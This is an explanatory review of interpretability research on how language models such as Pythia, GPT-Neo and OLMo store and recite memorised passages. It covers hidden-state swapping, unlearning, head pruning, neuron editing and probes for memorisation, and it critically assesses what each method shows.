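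Given altered versions of the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, Pythia-6.9B still recited the ending when the prompt began with "Mrs and Mr Dursley", moved the family to Oak Street, or described "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one". But when "proud to say" was changed to "glad to say", the model wrote that the Dursleys were delighted to have a young man staying with them, and that a couple called Kingsley had a baby boy. It wrote that the Weasleys were perfectly normal when the prompt had them "residing at four Privet Drive", but that they were expecting their first child when the prompt gave their address as "number four, Privet Drive".

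The model clearly doesn't need the exact prompt to recite the passage, but it is less clear that it relies on the prompt's abstract meaning. Every successful prompt that Huang and colleagues print keeps either "Dursley" or "Privet Drive", and small changes in phrasing had unpredictable effects. They acknowledge that prompts with similar meanings do not always work, but report that substituting related words triggered recitation more often than substituting random ones.

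### Moving states into the control model

The researchers used the control model, which had never trained on the planted passages, to measure how much general language ability contributes. On its own, it correctly predicted about a quarter of roughly 2,000 tokens that the treatment model had recited from 120 sequences. The share was probably higher for ordinary prose, because some of the sequences were shuffled and a model can rarely guess the next token in those.

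The deletion experiments by Liu and colleagues gave a higher figure, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model still completed a significant fraction of 1,000 sequences removed from its training data. But deleting exact copies can leave near-duplicates behind. The Stanford figure of a quarter is a better estimate of what general ability alone can do, because those passages had no close copies in the Pile.

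The researchers set these tokens aside and used the rest to test whether hidden states can transfer a memory from one model to the other. They gave both models the same trigger, copied the treatment model's hidden states at one layer into the control model, and let the control model continue the text. Copying states between the models is possible because they started from the same checkpoint and trained on almost the same text.

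When researchers copied the treatment model's states after the last layer into the control model, the control model produced the next memorised token 85% of the time. That mainly confirms that the method works, because hardly any computation remains at that point. Copying states never made the control model recite the passage, whichever layer they came from. It sometimes produced one or two correct tokens, but almost never four in a row. The treatment model's weights must therefore contribute something new as the recitation goes on.

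A further test asks which components had to change for the model to memorise the passages. Take the MLP in one layer. The researchers copied the surrounding states from the treatment model and measured how often the control model produced the memorised token under three conditions:

- **None:** the control model's MLP works on its own input.
- **In:** the control model's MLP works on the treatment model's input.
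- **Out:** the treatment model's MLP output replaces the control model's.

They then calculated

R = (In − None) / (Out − None).

Suppose the success rates are 10%, 40% and 60%. R is then (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 60%. This means that the control model's MLP can produce 60% of the increase in success rate if it receives the right input, although it never trained on the passage. The researchers made the same calculation for attention.

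In most layers, R was above 50% for both the MLP and attention, but it was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues say these four components probably store memorised information. Even these could be partly replaced by the control model's versions, so they argue that fully isolating the stored information would be difficult even for a single token.

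High values of R are partly a result of the design. The two models were trained separately for only a short time, so most of their components should be nearly interchangeable however passages are stored. The lower values in a few early layers are more informative and suggest that storage is at least partly concentrated. Dentan and colleagues agree that the model fills gaps between remembered tokens, but they place this ability in short-range attention in the last layers, separate from the layers that matter most for unmemorised text.

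### Training with frozen attention heads

Copying states shows what a model uses after it has memorised a passage. To find out which parts of a model must change for it to memorise one, Huang and colleagues trained one version of the 160-million-parameter model in which only the MLPs could change, and another in which only the attention heads could.

When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention heads still memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what it memorised when all its weights could change. The researchers conclude that memorisation requires changes to the MLPs but can largely reuse the attention patterns the model learned from other text.

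Neither restricted version memorised a passage that appeared once in every 50,000 examples. The model can therefore memorise with frozen attention heads only when a passage is repeated often. The MLPs contain 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads 17%, so some of the MLPs' advantage may come from having more weights to change.

### Does unlearning remove the passage?

If a memorised passage has no single location, methods that try to delete it may only block one route to it. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M, using 90 sequences that the model had memorised in its original training. For each sequence, they tried to make the model forget the 50 tokens that follow a 50-token prompt. They used three methods from earlier work:

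- **Gradient ascent** trains the model to give the passage a higher loss.
- **Sparse fine-tuning** changes only the 0.1% of weights that most affect the passage.
- **Neuron pruning** switches off 0.1% of the neurons, which are the individual units inside the MLPs.

They then altered the prompts. Shifted prompts ran up to 20 tokens further into the passage or left out some of the beginning, while reworded prompts replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens the model still got right. For altered prompts, this is the best result from any prompt of that kind.

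| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The researchers tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each sequence, and taking the best of so many attempts will raise the average even if the model remembers very little. Complete recitations are harder to explain this way. For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of sequences the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. In one case, gradient ascent had made the model garble a long string of hexadecimal digits. When the researchers cut five characters from the start of the prompt, the model reproduced the string perfectly. It could not have produced those digits from general language ability, so they must still have been in the weights.

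Neuron pruning was more robust, but it often made the model repeat itself. When asked to continue Shakespeare's first sonnet, the pruned model repeated a saying that compares the world to a book. Given a prompt a few lines longer, it completed the passage correctly.

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is so closely tied to general language ability that removing it without harming the model will be very difficult. The failed deletions support this less strongly than the swapping experiments do, because a deletion method can also fail by missing a separate record of the passage. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, also found that natural-sounding passages become entangled with general language ability. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, agree that memorisation is spread across many attention heads but disagree about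 how much suppressing it harms the model. They reduced recitation by 44–94% by switching off selected heads, with little or no loss on the benchmark they had used to choose those heads.

### Fresh memories in a small model

The planting and swapping experiments used only Pythia models, and most of the internal evidence comes from the 12-layer, 160-million-parameter version. Each run included only four to ten passages, mostly ordinary prose and code, and none had the hundreds of copies that a software licence can have.

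Continued training probably makes memorisation easier than original training does. To fit training on one graphics processor, the researchers used batches of 128 or 40 examples and cut each example from 2,048 tokens to 256. A planted passage therefore made up a much larger share of each update than it would have in Pythia's original training.

They also examined the models soon after the last copies of the passages appeared in training. In *Hubble*, models began to forget inserted texts once the copies stopped appearing. A passage that is still memorised tens of thousands of steps later has persisted through many unrelated updates, and the weights may store it differently from one the model has only just memorised.

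## Which layers and attention heads take part in recitation?

Several groups have searched trained models for the components involved in reciting passages memorised during the original training, and their findings conflict. One group found an attention head near the input, another found attention layers near the output, and a comparison of 20 models found different heads for different kinds of text. The findings conflict partly because the methods measure different things.

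### Three ways to find a component

Suppose a model continues "Permission is hereby" with "granted", and a researcher wants to know which components produce that word.

The method that needs the least computation uses gradients. For each weight in the model, the gradient measures how quickly the loss on "granted" would change if that weight changed slightly. A program can calculate the gradients for all the weights in one backward pass through the network. A large gradient shows that the prediction is sensitive to a weight, but only to tiny changes in it. An essential weight can still have a small gradient, because when the model is almost certain of "granted", a tiny change to the weight barely affects the loss.

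Ablation means switching a component off and checking whether the model still predicts "granted". If it doesn't, the model needed that component. But it may need the same component for all English text, so the researcher also has to test other passages. If the model still predicts "granted", another component may have compensated. The result also depends on what replaces the missing output. Zeros can put later layers into states that never occurred in training, so some researchers substitute the component's average output.

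The third method is to swap activations between runs. Huang and colleagues put hidden states from random text into a recitation to see which states it depended on. A researcher can also put activations from the recitation into a run on another text, to see which are enough to produce the recited word. Both results depend on which other text is used. If it is "Permission is not", the swap will find whatever distinguishes "hereby" from "not", but will miss any component that responds the same way to both texts.

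All three methods examine a model while it predicts, so they show which components it uses, and only indirectly where training stored the passage.

### An early head in GPT-Neo

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, relied mainly on gradients. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave the model 50-token prompts and compared 442 paragraphs for which it produced the next 50 tokens perfectly with 12,422 for which it got no more than the first ten right.

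Gradients were smaller overall for the memorised paragraphs than for the non-memorised ones, as expected when the loss is already low, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers, in both attention heads and MLPs. Partly memorised paragraphs fell in between.

To find weights that matter specifically for memorised text, Stoehr and colleagues calculated gradients for the goal of raising the loss on a memorised paragraph while leaving predictions on unmemorised ones unchanged. Head 2 in layer 1 stood out (they count from zero, so this is the second layer). The largest gradients were in its value weights, which determine what information the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

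This head attends mostly to rare words. In a newsletter sign-up notice, it attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in its layer attended more to punctuation and common words. Across the whole collection, its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use the rare words in a prompt as a signature to look up the paragraph.

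They also replaced the tokens of each prompt one at a time with random ones. Changing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens. This measure exaggerates the damage because it includes only the tokens before the first error. In one printed example, the model began its continuation with "03" instead of "three actions" but recited the rest of the notice as before. That continuation would score zero. On average, these replacements disrupted memorised paragraphs less than unmemorised ones.

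To check the gradient results, the researchers fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorised text, and disturbed other text less, than fine-tuning every weight. Changing a random 0.1% did not work. Changing the weights with the largest gradients can therefore stop a recitation, but this doesn't show that those weights contained the text. After Huang and colleagues used the same kind of sparse fine-tuning on this model, slightly altered prompts could still bring back many sequences in full.

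The evidence for the head comes from gradients and attention patterns. Other components stood out when Stoehr and colleagues swapped activations between original and altered prompts.

### Starting a recitation and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied the same GPT-Neo model but asked whether it uses different components to start a recitation and to continue one. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model completed perfectly and shortened each prompt until the recitation broke down, which gave them prompts one token away from reciting the passage. In one case the memorised text reads "is a Polish weightlifter. He", but with the shortened prompt the model writes "weightlifter who competed". Given the full stop, it returns to the memorised text.

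For the starting task, the researchers looked for the components that determine whether the model produces the memorised token, such as the full stop. They compared each shortened prompt with a similar, unmemorised text after which the model does predict that token. For the continuing task, they compared the prompt followed by the memorised token with the same prompt followed by the token the model itself predicted.

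In each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. To test a candidate circuit, they gave its connections activations from one text and all the others activations from the contrasting text. They then calculated

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′),

where *m* is the circuit's score, *b* is the whole model's score on the original text, and *b*′ is its score on the contrasting text. If these are 9, 10 and 2, faithfulness is 7/8, or about 88%. Lasy and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

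GPT-Neo 125M has roughly 32,500 connections, and swapping them one at a time would take too long. The researchers instead estimated the effect of each swap by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. They averaged the gradient over five points between the two inputs, since a single gradient can be close to zero even for an important connection.

The smallest starting circuit had 141 connections, and the smallest continuing circuit had 14. Disrupting the starting circuit also stopped recitations that were already under way, reducing the share of memorised tokens predicted correctly from 97% to about 13%. The continuing circuit had much less control over whether a recitation began, with a faithfulness of 0.41.

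Disruption also worked on other kinds of text. On web pages, disrupting the continuing circuit reduced correct predictions from 90.5% to 4.5%. Using the circuit to restore recitation raised correct predictions only from 5.2% to 23.8%. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the model has a small trigger circuit that is easy to disrupt, and more widely distributed storage that is hard to change.

The sizes of these circuits are less informative than they seem. In the continuing task, the two texts differ only in their last token, so a few connections carrying that token's identity might be enough to change the next prediction, whether or not the passage is memorised. The starting circuit may partly be a general one for choosing between a full stop and "who" in short biographies. It needed up to 5,614 connections when the researchers ran and scored the same task in other ways. Neither circuit worked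 when they replaced activations with zeros or averages rather than with activations from the matched text. Lasy and colleagues doubt that 14 connections are the complete mechanism.

### Bypassing attention near the output

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) switched off attention one layer at a time in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. They made every token in the layer attend only to itself, because setting the attention output to zero can make a model produce gibberish. The MLP still worked, but the layer could no longer bring in information from earlier tokens.

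The tests used about 15,000 highly memorised sequences for each model family. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has 24 layers, bypassing attention in any one of roughly the last seven layers greatly reduced exact recitation but barely lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks. Bypassing attention in an early layer also stopped recitation, but only because the model broke down. It produced strings of words such as "The" and "And", and its benchmark accuracy fell to chance.

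The pattern was the same in Pythia, although larger models kept more of their memorised text. Scores fell less on reasoning tests than on tests of language understanding. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is mainly responsible for memorisation.

They support this with a mathematical bound on how much a bypass can change a layer's output for one token. Leaving out a small error term, it is

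change ≤ (1 + ‖*W*‖) × *M* × (1 − *α*).

Here *α* is the share of attention that the token already gave to itself, *M* is the largest distance between its vector and any other token's, and ‖*W*‖ is the most that the MLP, treated as a linear function, can stretch a vector. If a token already attends mostly to itself, the bypass has little effect. A second bound limits how much a change in one layer can grow in the next. Both bounds are upper limits, so they show only that early changes could grow, and neither is specific to memorised text.

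A more serious problem is that the experiments compare two outcomes that are not equally sensitive. An exact match fails if one token in 50 is wrong, whereas a multiple-choice answer can stay the same even when the model is considerably disturbed. If a bypass left each token with a 98% chance of being right, only 36% of 50-token recitations would be exact (0.98⁵⁰), but benchmark scores might hardly change. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens, and these fell too, but one early mistake can change all the text after it. A fairer comparison would measure how often the same bypass changes the model's continuations of unmemorised text.

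### Predictable text and recalled text

Dentan and colleagues suggest that Stoehr and Menta reached different conclusions because they studied different kinds of memorised text. They call a memorised sequence "guessed" if the prompt largely determines the continuation, as with repetitive text or code that follows a strict pattern. They call all other memorised sequences "recalled".

For each layer of Pythia-2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, researchers made a 64-by-64 grid showing how strongly every token attends to every earlier one. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify sequences from these grids as guessed, recalled or unmemorised. The networks achieved an F1 score of at least 89% on every class, compared with 64.7% on the worst class when they used Prashanth and colleagues' categories. F1 combines how many members of a class a network finds with how often it is right when it assigns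 that class. Classifying into three classes is easier than into four, but the three-class scheme still clearly outperformed the best four-class scheme after a correction for this.

The researchers then traced which parts of the grids the networks relied on in Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers:

- For guessed text, the lower layers mattered most, with a peak at layer 6. Tokens in the continuation attended to related tokens in the prompt, such as earlier copies of a repeated phrase.
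- For recalled text, the last layers mattered most, from about layer 31. Each token attended to the few tokens just before it.
- For unmemorised text, the middle layers mattered most.

Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr's data were code, which could explain why Stoehr's results emphasise the lower layers. If ordinary text relies mainly on the middle layers, that could explain why Menta and colleagues were able to bypass the last layers with little loss of performance.

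This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test. Menta's Pythia sequences came from the public lists, which also contain code and repetitive text. If Dentan and colleagues are right, bypassing late attention should affect recalled sequences much more than guessed ones. They propose running such ablations separately for each kind of text but did not run them. Their networks also used only attention, and a pattern that helps to identify recalled text may not be what produces it.

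### Twenty models compared

All of these studies used GPT-Neo or Pythia models, both trained on the Pile. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (March 2026), Chen, Han and Miyao compared 20 models from six families (Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo), ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They sampled 300,000 training sequences from each domain, or kind of text, and applied the usual test with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation.

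Within each model family, the share of sequences memorised rose nearly linearly with model size on logarithmic scales. The differences between families were much larger, up to about a hundredfold. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, memorised nearly 10% of its sequences, while the first OLMo models memorised the smallest share. OLMo 3 is more capable than OLMo 2 but memorised a smaller share at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set.

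In nearly every model, most sequences scored close to zero and a smaller group scored 100%, with few in between. Larger models also tended to need less of the prompt. In Pythia and StarCoder, half the prompt or less was often enough to recover the whole continuation. This trend stalled between about 7 and 13 billion parameters and resumed at 32 billion.

Code and other highly structured text made up about three-quarters of what Pythia memorised. Free-form prose rose from 5.5% to 8.6% of the memorised text as the models grew from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In OLMo 2, prose made up about 45%, but that figure includes a large mixed category, so the two model families aren't directly comparable.

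Chen and colleagues next used the logit lens to track the probability of the next token through the layers. For both memorised and unmemorised text, the probability rose slowly at first and then jumped in the later layers, so the jump itself can't be a sign of recitation. But memorised tokens reached a much higher probability in those layers, well before the last one. The slow start may be partly due to the logit lens, which often reads early layers poorly.

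In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states at the first layer, at 10–50% of the states' typical size. They compared each later layer with the same layer in an undisturbed run. The two runs differed most in the early layers and less in the later ones, so the models evidently corrected some of the disturbance. The models recovered less well on memorised text, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that recitation relies on specific, sensitive pathways.

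This seems to contradict Stoehr and colleagues, who found memorised paragraphs harder to disrupt. But when one word is replaced, the model can still identify the passage from the rest of the prompt, while noise in the hidden states affects every cue at once. The groups' measurements also differed, since Stoehr's team compared the output and Chen's compared internal states.

Chen and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They ranked the heads by how far the model's output then departed from the memorised text, and compared the top 20% across sequences. Overlap here is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%, because 4% of heads would be on both and 36% on at least one.

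| Model | Average overlap within a domain | Average overlap between two domains | Heads important in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 58.0% | 46.2% | 1.56% |
| Pythia-12B | 67.6% | 15.0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 57.7% | 52.1% | 4.69% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 91.2% | 20.8% | 3.12% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 96.6% | 22.5% | 1.37% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 83.9% | 17.7% | 0.44% |
| StarCoder 7B | 96.8% | 13.6% | 0% |

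In the larger models, sequences from the same domain relied on largely the same heads, while different domains shared few more than chance would predict. Only a handful of heads were important in every domain. In Pythia-6.9B it was one head out of 1,024. (The domains differ between families, and a head is more likely to count as important in all of them when there are fewer, so the last column is only a rough comparison.)

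In Pythia-12B and OLMo 2 13B, the two models Chen and colleagues examined most closely, the widely shared heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, though OLMo 2 also had some in later layers. Models from the same family had similar distributions of important heads across their layers, and so did the three generations of OLMo. StarCoder differed most from the rest. A head found in GPT-Neo may therefore have no counterpart in another family.

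Chen and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve the memorised content and later layers turn it into a confident prediction. They regard the heads shared by all domains as candidates for memorisation itself. However, they ranked heads only on memorised sequences, so a head that matters for every memorised piece of code may be one that the model needs to write any code. Telling these apart would require the same ranking for unmemorised text from the same domain.

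### Pruning hundreds of heads

If recitation depended on a few heads, it should stop when those heads are removed but not when others are. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro instead looked for heads that a model could do without on ordinary text. They gave every head an on-off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on a benchmark. They didn't use any memorised text to choose the heads.

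The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, when the benchmark was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Heads switched off | Heads left | Perplexity on WikiText | Memorised sequences still recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Chosen by training | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| Chosen at random | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |

With the trained selection, recitation fell by 91.5% while prediction on WikiText improved. Random pruning stopped slightly more recitation, but it ruined the model. A different selection, trained on the LAMBADA benchmark, left 642 heads in place, and the model recited 1,133 sequences. Since different selections worked, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads.

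They also measured the gap between the scores of the model's top two tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, this gap averaged 8.79 on memorised text, which makes the first token typically about 6,600 times as probable as the second. After pruning, the gap fell to 3.60, which makes it about 37 times as probable. On unmemorised text the gap hardly changed, from 2.01 to 1.86. Recitation probably drops because many heads had been raising the score of the same token, and without them another token scores highest more often. But the researchers did not match the two kinds of text for predictability, so the change may not be specific to memorisation.

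How much pruning harms other abilities is mostly unknown. The researchers tested each pruned model on the same benchmark they used to choose which heads to prune, though on separate text. It is hard to believe that all 729 heads pruned from GPT-2 XL are useless. Some may be needed for factual recall or long documents, which neither benchmark tests well. The pruned models might also recite more if prompted differently, because pruning leaves all the other weights unchanged.

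### Editing a neuron's output

MLPs, like attention heads, contribute to every prediction. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by its current activation. Switching off a neuron removes its contribution to predictions on other text as well as on the memorised passage.

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, instead change the vector so that it lowers the score of one word in the memorised passage. They calculate the change that comes closest to doing this without affecting the scores of all other words. Their full method repeats this at several positions in the passage, choosing those where a small change should have the most effect.

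The method was tested on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced almost exactly for 20 tokens. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of generating text, came close to the original. The table compares two versions of the method with REVS, an earlier way of editing the same kind of vector. The fourth column covers other contexts where the correct next word was one of the edited words.

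| Method | Average edits per passage | Passages still recoverable | Other contexts disrupted | Rise in perplexity after editing 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 edits | 5 | 24.45% | 19.31% | 52.88 |
| Up to 20 edits | 19 | 2.05% | 53.34% | 255.17 |
| REVS | 376 | 32.02% | 4.06% | 2.10 |

Editing one passage barely changed scores on general benchmarks, but it did considerable damage in contexts that needed the same words. The damage also accumulated with further edits. With up to five edits per passage, perplexity rose from 16.59 by only 1.30 after 50 passages. After 100 passages, accuracy on a question-answering test had fallen by 15 percentage points, and perplexity had risen by between 1.51 and 107.65, depending on the order of the edits. The advantage over REVS disappeared on the three other models tested, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

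The new method made between 84% and 91% of its edits in the last eight layers, compared with 48% for REVS. The location of these edits partly reflects the search method, which selects layers and neurons by how directly they raise the score of the next word. These are expected to be in late layers, so the result is not strong evidence that memorised passages are stored near the output.

### Does removal show where a passage was stored?

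If a late attention head copies information about "Permission" to a later position, where an MLP uses it to predict "hereby", switching off the head would stop the recitation even if the licence were stored entirely in the MLP. Stopping the recitation therefore doesn't show that the head stores the text. The same objection applies to any study that locates memorised text by removing it.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, designed two tests of localisation methods. In the first, they write new information into a small set of weights and check whether a method can find those weights. In the second, they switch off the neurons a method selects and measure how much of a passage memorised in ordinary training disappears. Only the first test has a known correct answer. The second can show that the selected neurons matter for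 recitation, but not that they contained the passage. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the tests showed that the methods can find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but that removing these neurons often affects other memorised sequences too.

In Hakimi and colleagues' experiments, setting neurons to zero was much less effective at suppressing recitation than editing their vectors. In the example they print, the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model recited the same continuation with the neuron set to zero and changed it only after the edit. Since removing the neuron's contribution made no difference, the edit must have worked by adding a signal against the correct word. Hakimi and colleagues note that suppressing a passage does not establish that the information is gone.

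Chang and colleagues' first test also has a weakness, because the researchers decide in advance to store the information in a few weights. A method that finds the information there might fail on a passage that ordinary training has spread over many weights.

Experiments that control which weights can change during training give more direct evidence about where passages are stored. When Huang and colleagues froze the attention heads of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, it could still memorise frequently repeated passages, so the new information must have gone into other weights. A model can therefore depend on an attention head to recite a passage even though learning the passage did not change that head. The head may be doing what it does for any text, bringing information from earlier words to where the MLPs can use it.

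## Can hidden states show that a passage has been memorised?

Researchers who use ablation or editing test for memorisation by checking a model's output, so they can't easily tell whether a passage has been removed or the model still stores it but no longer outputs it. A probe might be able to distinguish the two, because it uses the hidden states and could in principle detect a memorised passage that never appears in the output.

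It is hard to tell what a successful probe has detected, because memorised passages also differ from other text in other ways. They contain particular words, they often belong to a familiar kind of writing, such as licences or famous speeches, and the model predicts them confidently. A probe could use any of these differences to separate them from other text.

### Learning the words instead

Rupa and Andy got perfect scores on single pairs, such as the MIT licence and one paraphrase. These scores are not evidence of memorisation, because any network has different hidden states at "granted" and "denied".

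*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) explains a standard check for this problem, the control task, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs may only have learned that "cat" is usually a noun. In a control task, researchers give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If this probe also does well, it can learn each word's label by rote, so success on the real labels means little.

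*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes the same danger in arithmetic. A probe trained to find the answer to a sum in the hidden states may instead learn that 1 and 7 make 8. The logit lens requires no training, so it can only show what the hidden states already contain.

Another check is to compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses only the words. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which studied whether hidden states show which capabilities a request calls for, tested its probes on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about the property that the wording disguised 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text-only classifiers. A probe for memorisation should have to pass a similar test.

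### Testing on an unseen passage

Rupa and Andy designed a procedure that prevents a probe from succeeding by learning one passage's words. It works as follows:

1. Collect several passages that the model has memorised, and write two paraphrases of each that it has not. For the MIT licence, one paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied" and the other "Authorization is hereby withheld".
2. Put 24 neutral openings in front of every text, one at a time, and record the hidden state at the last token.
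3. Train a probe at each layer to separate the memorised passages from their first paraphrases, leaving out one passage and its paraphrase.
4. Test the probe on the pair left out. Repeat this for every passage and average the results.
5. Do the same with the first paraphrases against the second ones, none of which the model has memorised.
6. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

The probe can succeed in step 4 only if the memorised passages have something in common. Steps 5 and 6 account for differences between the two sets of texts that are unrelated to memorisation. In the middle of Mistral-7B, a larger open model, the probes distinguished one set of paraphrases from the other about 80% of the time. Without the subtraction, all of that accuracy would have looked like a sign of memorisation.

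| Model | Memorised passages | Average gap across layers | Largest gap at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | +0.35 | +0.54 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.19 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.30 | +0.47 |

At the last layer of Pythia-70M, for example, the probe classified 99.2% of the unseen texts correctly, against 45.5% for paraphrases alone, a gap of 0.54. The average gap was similar across four sizes of Pythia, up to 1 billion parameters, when Rupa and Andy used the same seven passages for all of them.

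The samples are very small, since 24 versions of the same licence should count as only one example. "Memorised" is also a loose label, because Rupa and Andy chose the passages by their average loss. The BSD licence counted as memorised by Pythia-70M with a loss of 1.99 nats per token, which means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of only about 14%.

### The same test on an untrained network

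Rupa and Andy ran the test on an untrained copy of Pythia-70M and found an average gap of +0.19, compared with +0.32 for the trained model on the same seven passages. The untrained model's gap should be close to zero, because a network with random weights can't have memorised anything, but it was about 60% as large as the trained model's.

The likely cause is wording, because hidden states depend on the input words even in an untrained network. If the paraphrases resemble each other more than they resemble the originals, a probe can learn to recognise paraphrases by their wording. Comparing paraphrases with other paraphrases would not correct for this.

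The two networks do differ in where the gap occurs. In the untrained network, the gap was largest at the first layer (+0.33) and had vanished by the last (−0.04). In the trained network, it was largest at the fourth layer (+0.64) and was still +0.24 at the last. This is why Rupa and Andy base their claims on the deeper layers. Training clearly widens the gap there, but it also teaches a network about genre and makes it more confident about common phrases, so the increase may not come from memorisation.

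Their other controls give mixed support:

- **Legal style.** A probe on GPT-2 Medium labelled only 14.9% of 19 unmemorised legal passages as memorised, so it was not just detecting legal language.
- **Vocabulary.** When memorised and control texts had the same opening and a similar mix of tokens, accuracy on Pythia-70M was between 59% and 73%. The signal survived, but it was much weaker than in the main test.
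- **Known training text.** In a larger test with 30 passages from the Pile, the gap reached +0.41. The model predicted 98% of tokens correctly in the memorised group and 35% in the controls. But both groups came from its training data, and 28 of the 30 passages were from GitHub, so the probe may have been separating predictable code from unpredictable code.

A probe that works on one kind of memorised text may fail on another. In a further experiment, Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a planted secret until the model gave each token a probability of about 99%. The probe trained on licences and boilerplate classified this secret at chance level at almost every layer. They conclude that the two kinds of memorisation leave different traces, but the probe may have learned to recognise licences and boilerplate rather than memorisation.

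### Removing the probe's direction

A linear probe works by measuring how far a hidden state extends in one direction. If the model used that direction to recite a passage, removing it should stop the recitation. Rupa and Andy removed it at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M by replacing each hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*,

where *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1.

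The gap at that layer fell from +0.64 to +0.16, but the model kept reciting, and recall fell by at most 0.116 nats per token in any of the seven passages. For a passage such as the MIT licence, where the right token typically has a probability of 54%, a fall of that size would reduce the probability to about 48%.

The probe can therefore detect a signal that the model hardly needs to recite a passage. Rupa and Andy describe this signal and recitation as separable, but the experiment removed only one direction at one layer. The gap partly recovered by the sixth layer, evidently because later layers reconstructed some of the signal from what remained. The model could be using the same information in several directions.

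### Does the signal survive unlearning?

If probes detect something separate from recitation, unlearning methods may stop the recitation without removing what the probes detect. Rupa and Andy tested their own method and four published ones on Pythia-70M. The second column shows how far the average log-probability of the memorised passages fell.

| Method | Fall in recall (nats per token) | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
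|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,199 | 92.9% |
| NPO, a more stable relative of gradient ascent | 18.99 | 491 | 92.9% |
| RMU, which redirects hidden states | 0.02 | 285 | 85.7% |
| Training to refuse | 1.05 | 241 | 92.9% |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.25 | 216 | 100% |

Probe-geometry alignment is Rupa and Andy's own method. It trains the model to give each memorised passage and its control the same value along the probe's direction, and it recalculates that direction as the model changes. It did the least damage to other text. A new probe, trained after the alignment, put every left-out passage in the wrong class, so its raw accuracy was 0%. This does not show that the signal was erased, because swapping the two labels makes the probe right every time. Rupa and Andy therefore report accuracy or 1 minus accuracy, whichever is higher, which is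 why the last column shows 100%.

This correction is sensible, but it also raises the scores of useless probes. With seven passages, a probe that guesses averages about 66%. When the researchers shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, the 95th percentile of accuracy was 92.9%, the same as most of the figures in the table. The table uses a single layer, so the threshold for it should be lower. If the probe was partly detecting wording or genre, unlearning would leave its accuracy unchanged anyway, because the text of the passages stays the same.

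Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer network with 32 attention heads to recite one planted sentence, and found that the recitation depended on a single head in the first layer. Editing that head cut the sentence's probability from 1 to about 0.0001, while probe accuracy stayed at 100%. This experiment has a related flaw, because the network had memorised only one sentence and the probe could succeed by learning that sentence. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that probes on such networks reach 100% by construction.

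After an edit to the head's value weights, one training step on the secret was enough to restore the recitation, but fifty steps on other text of the same kind did not restore it.

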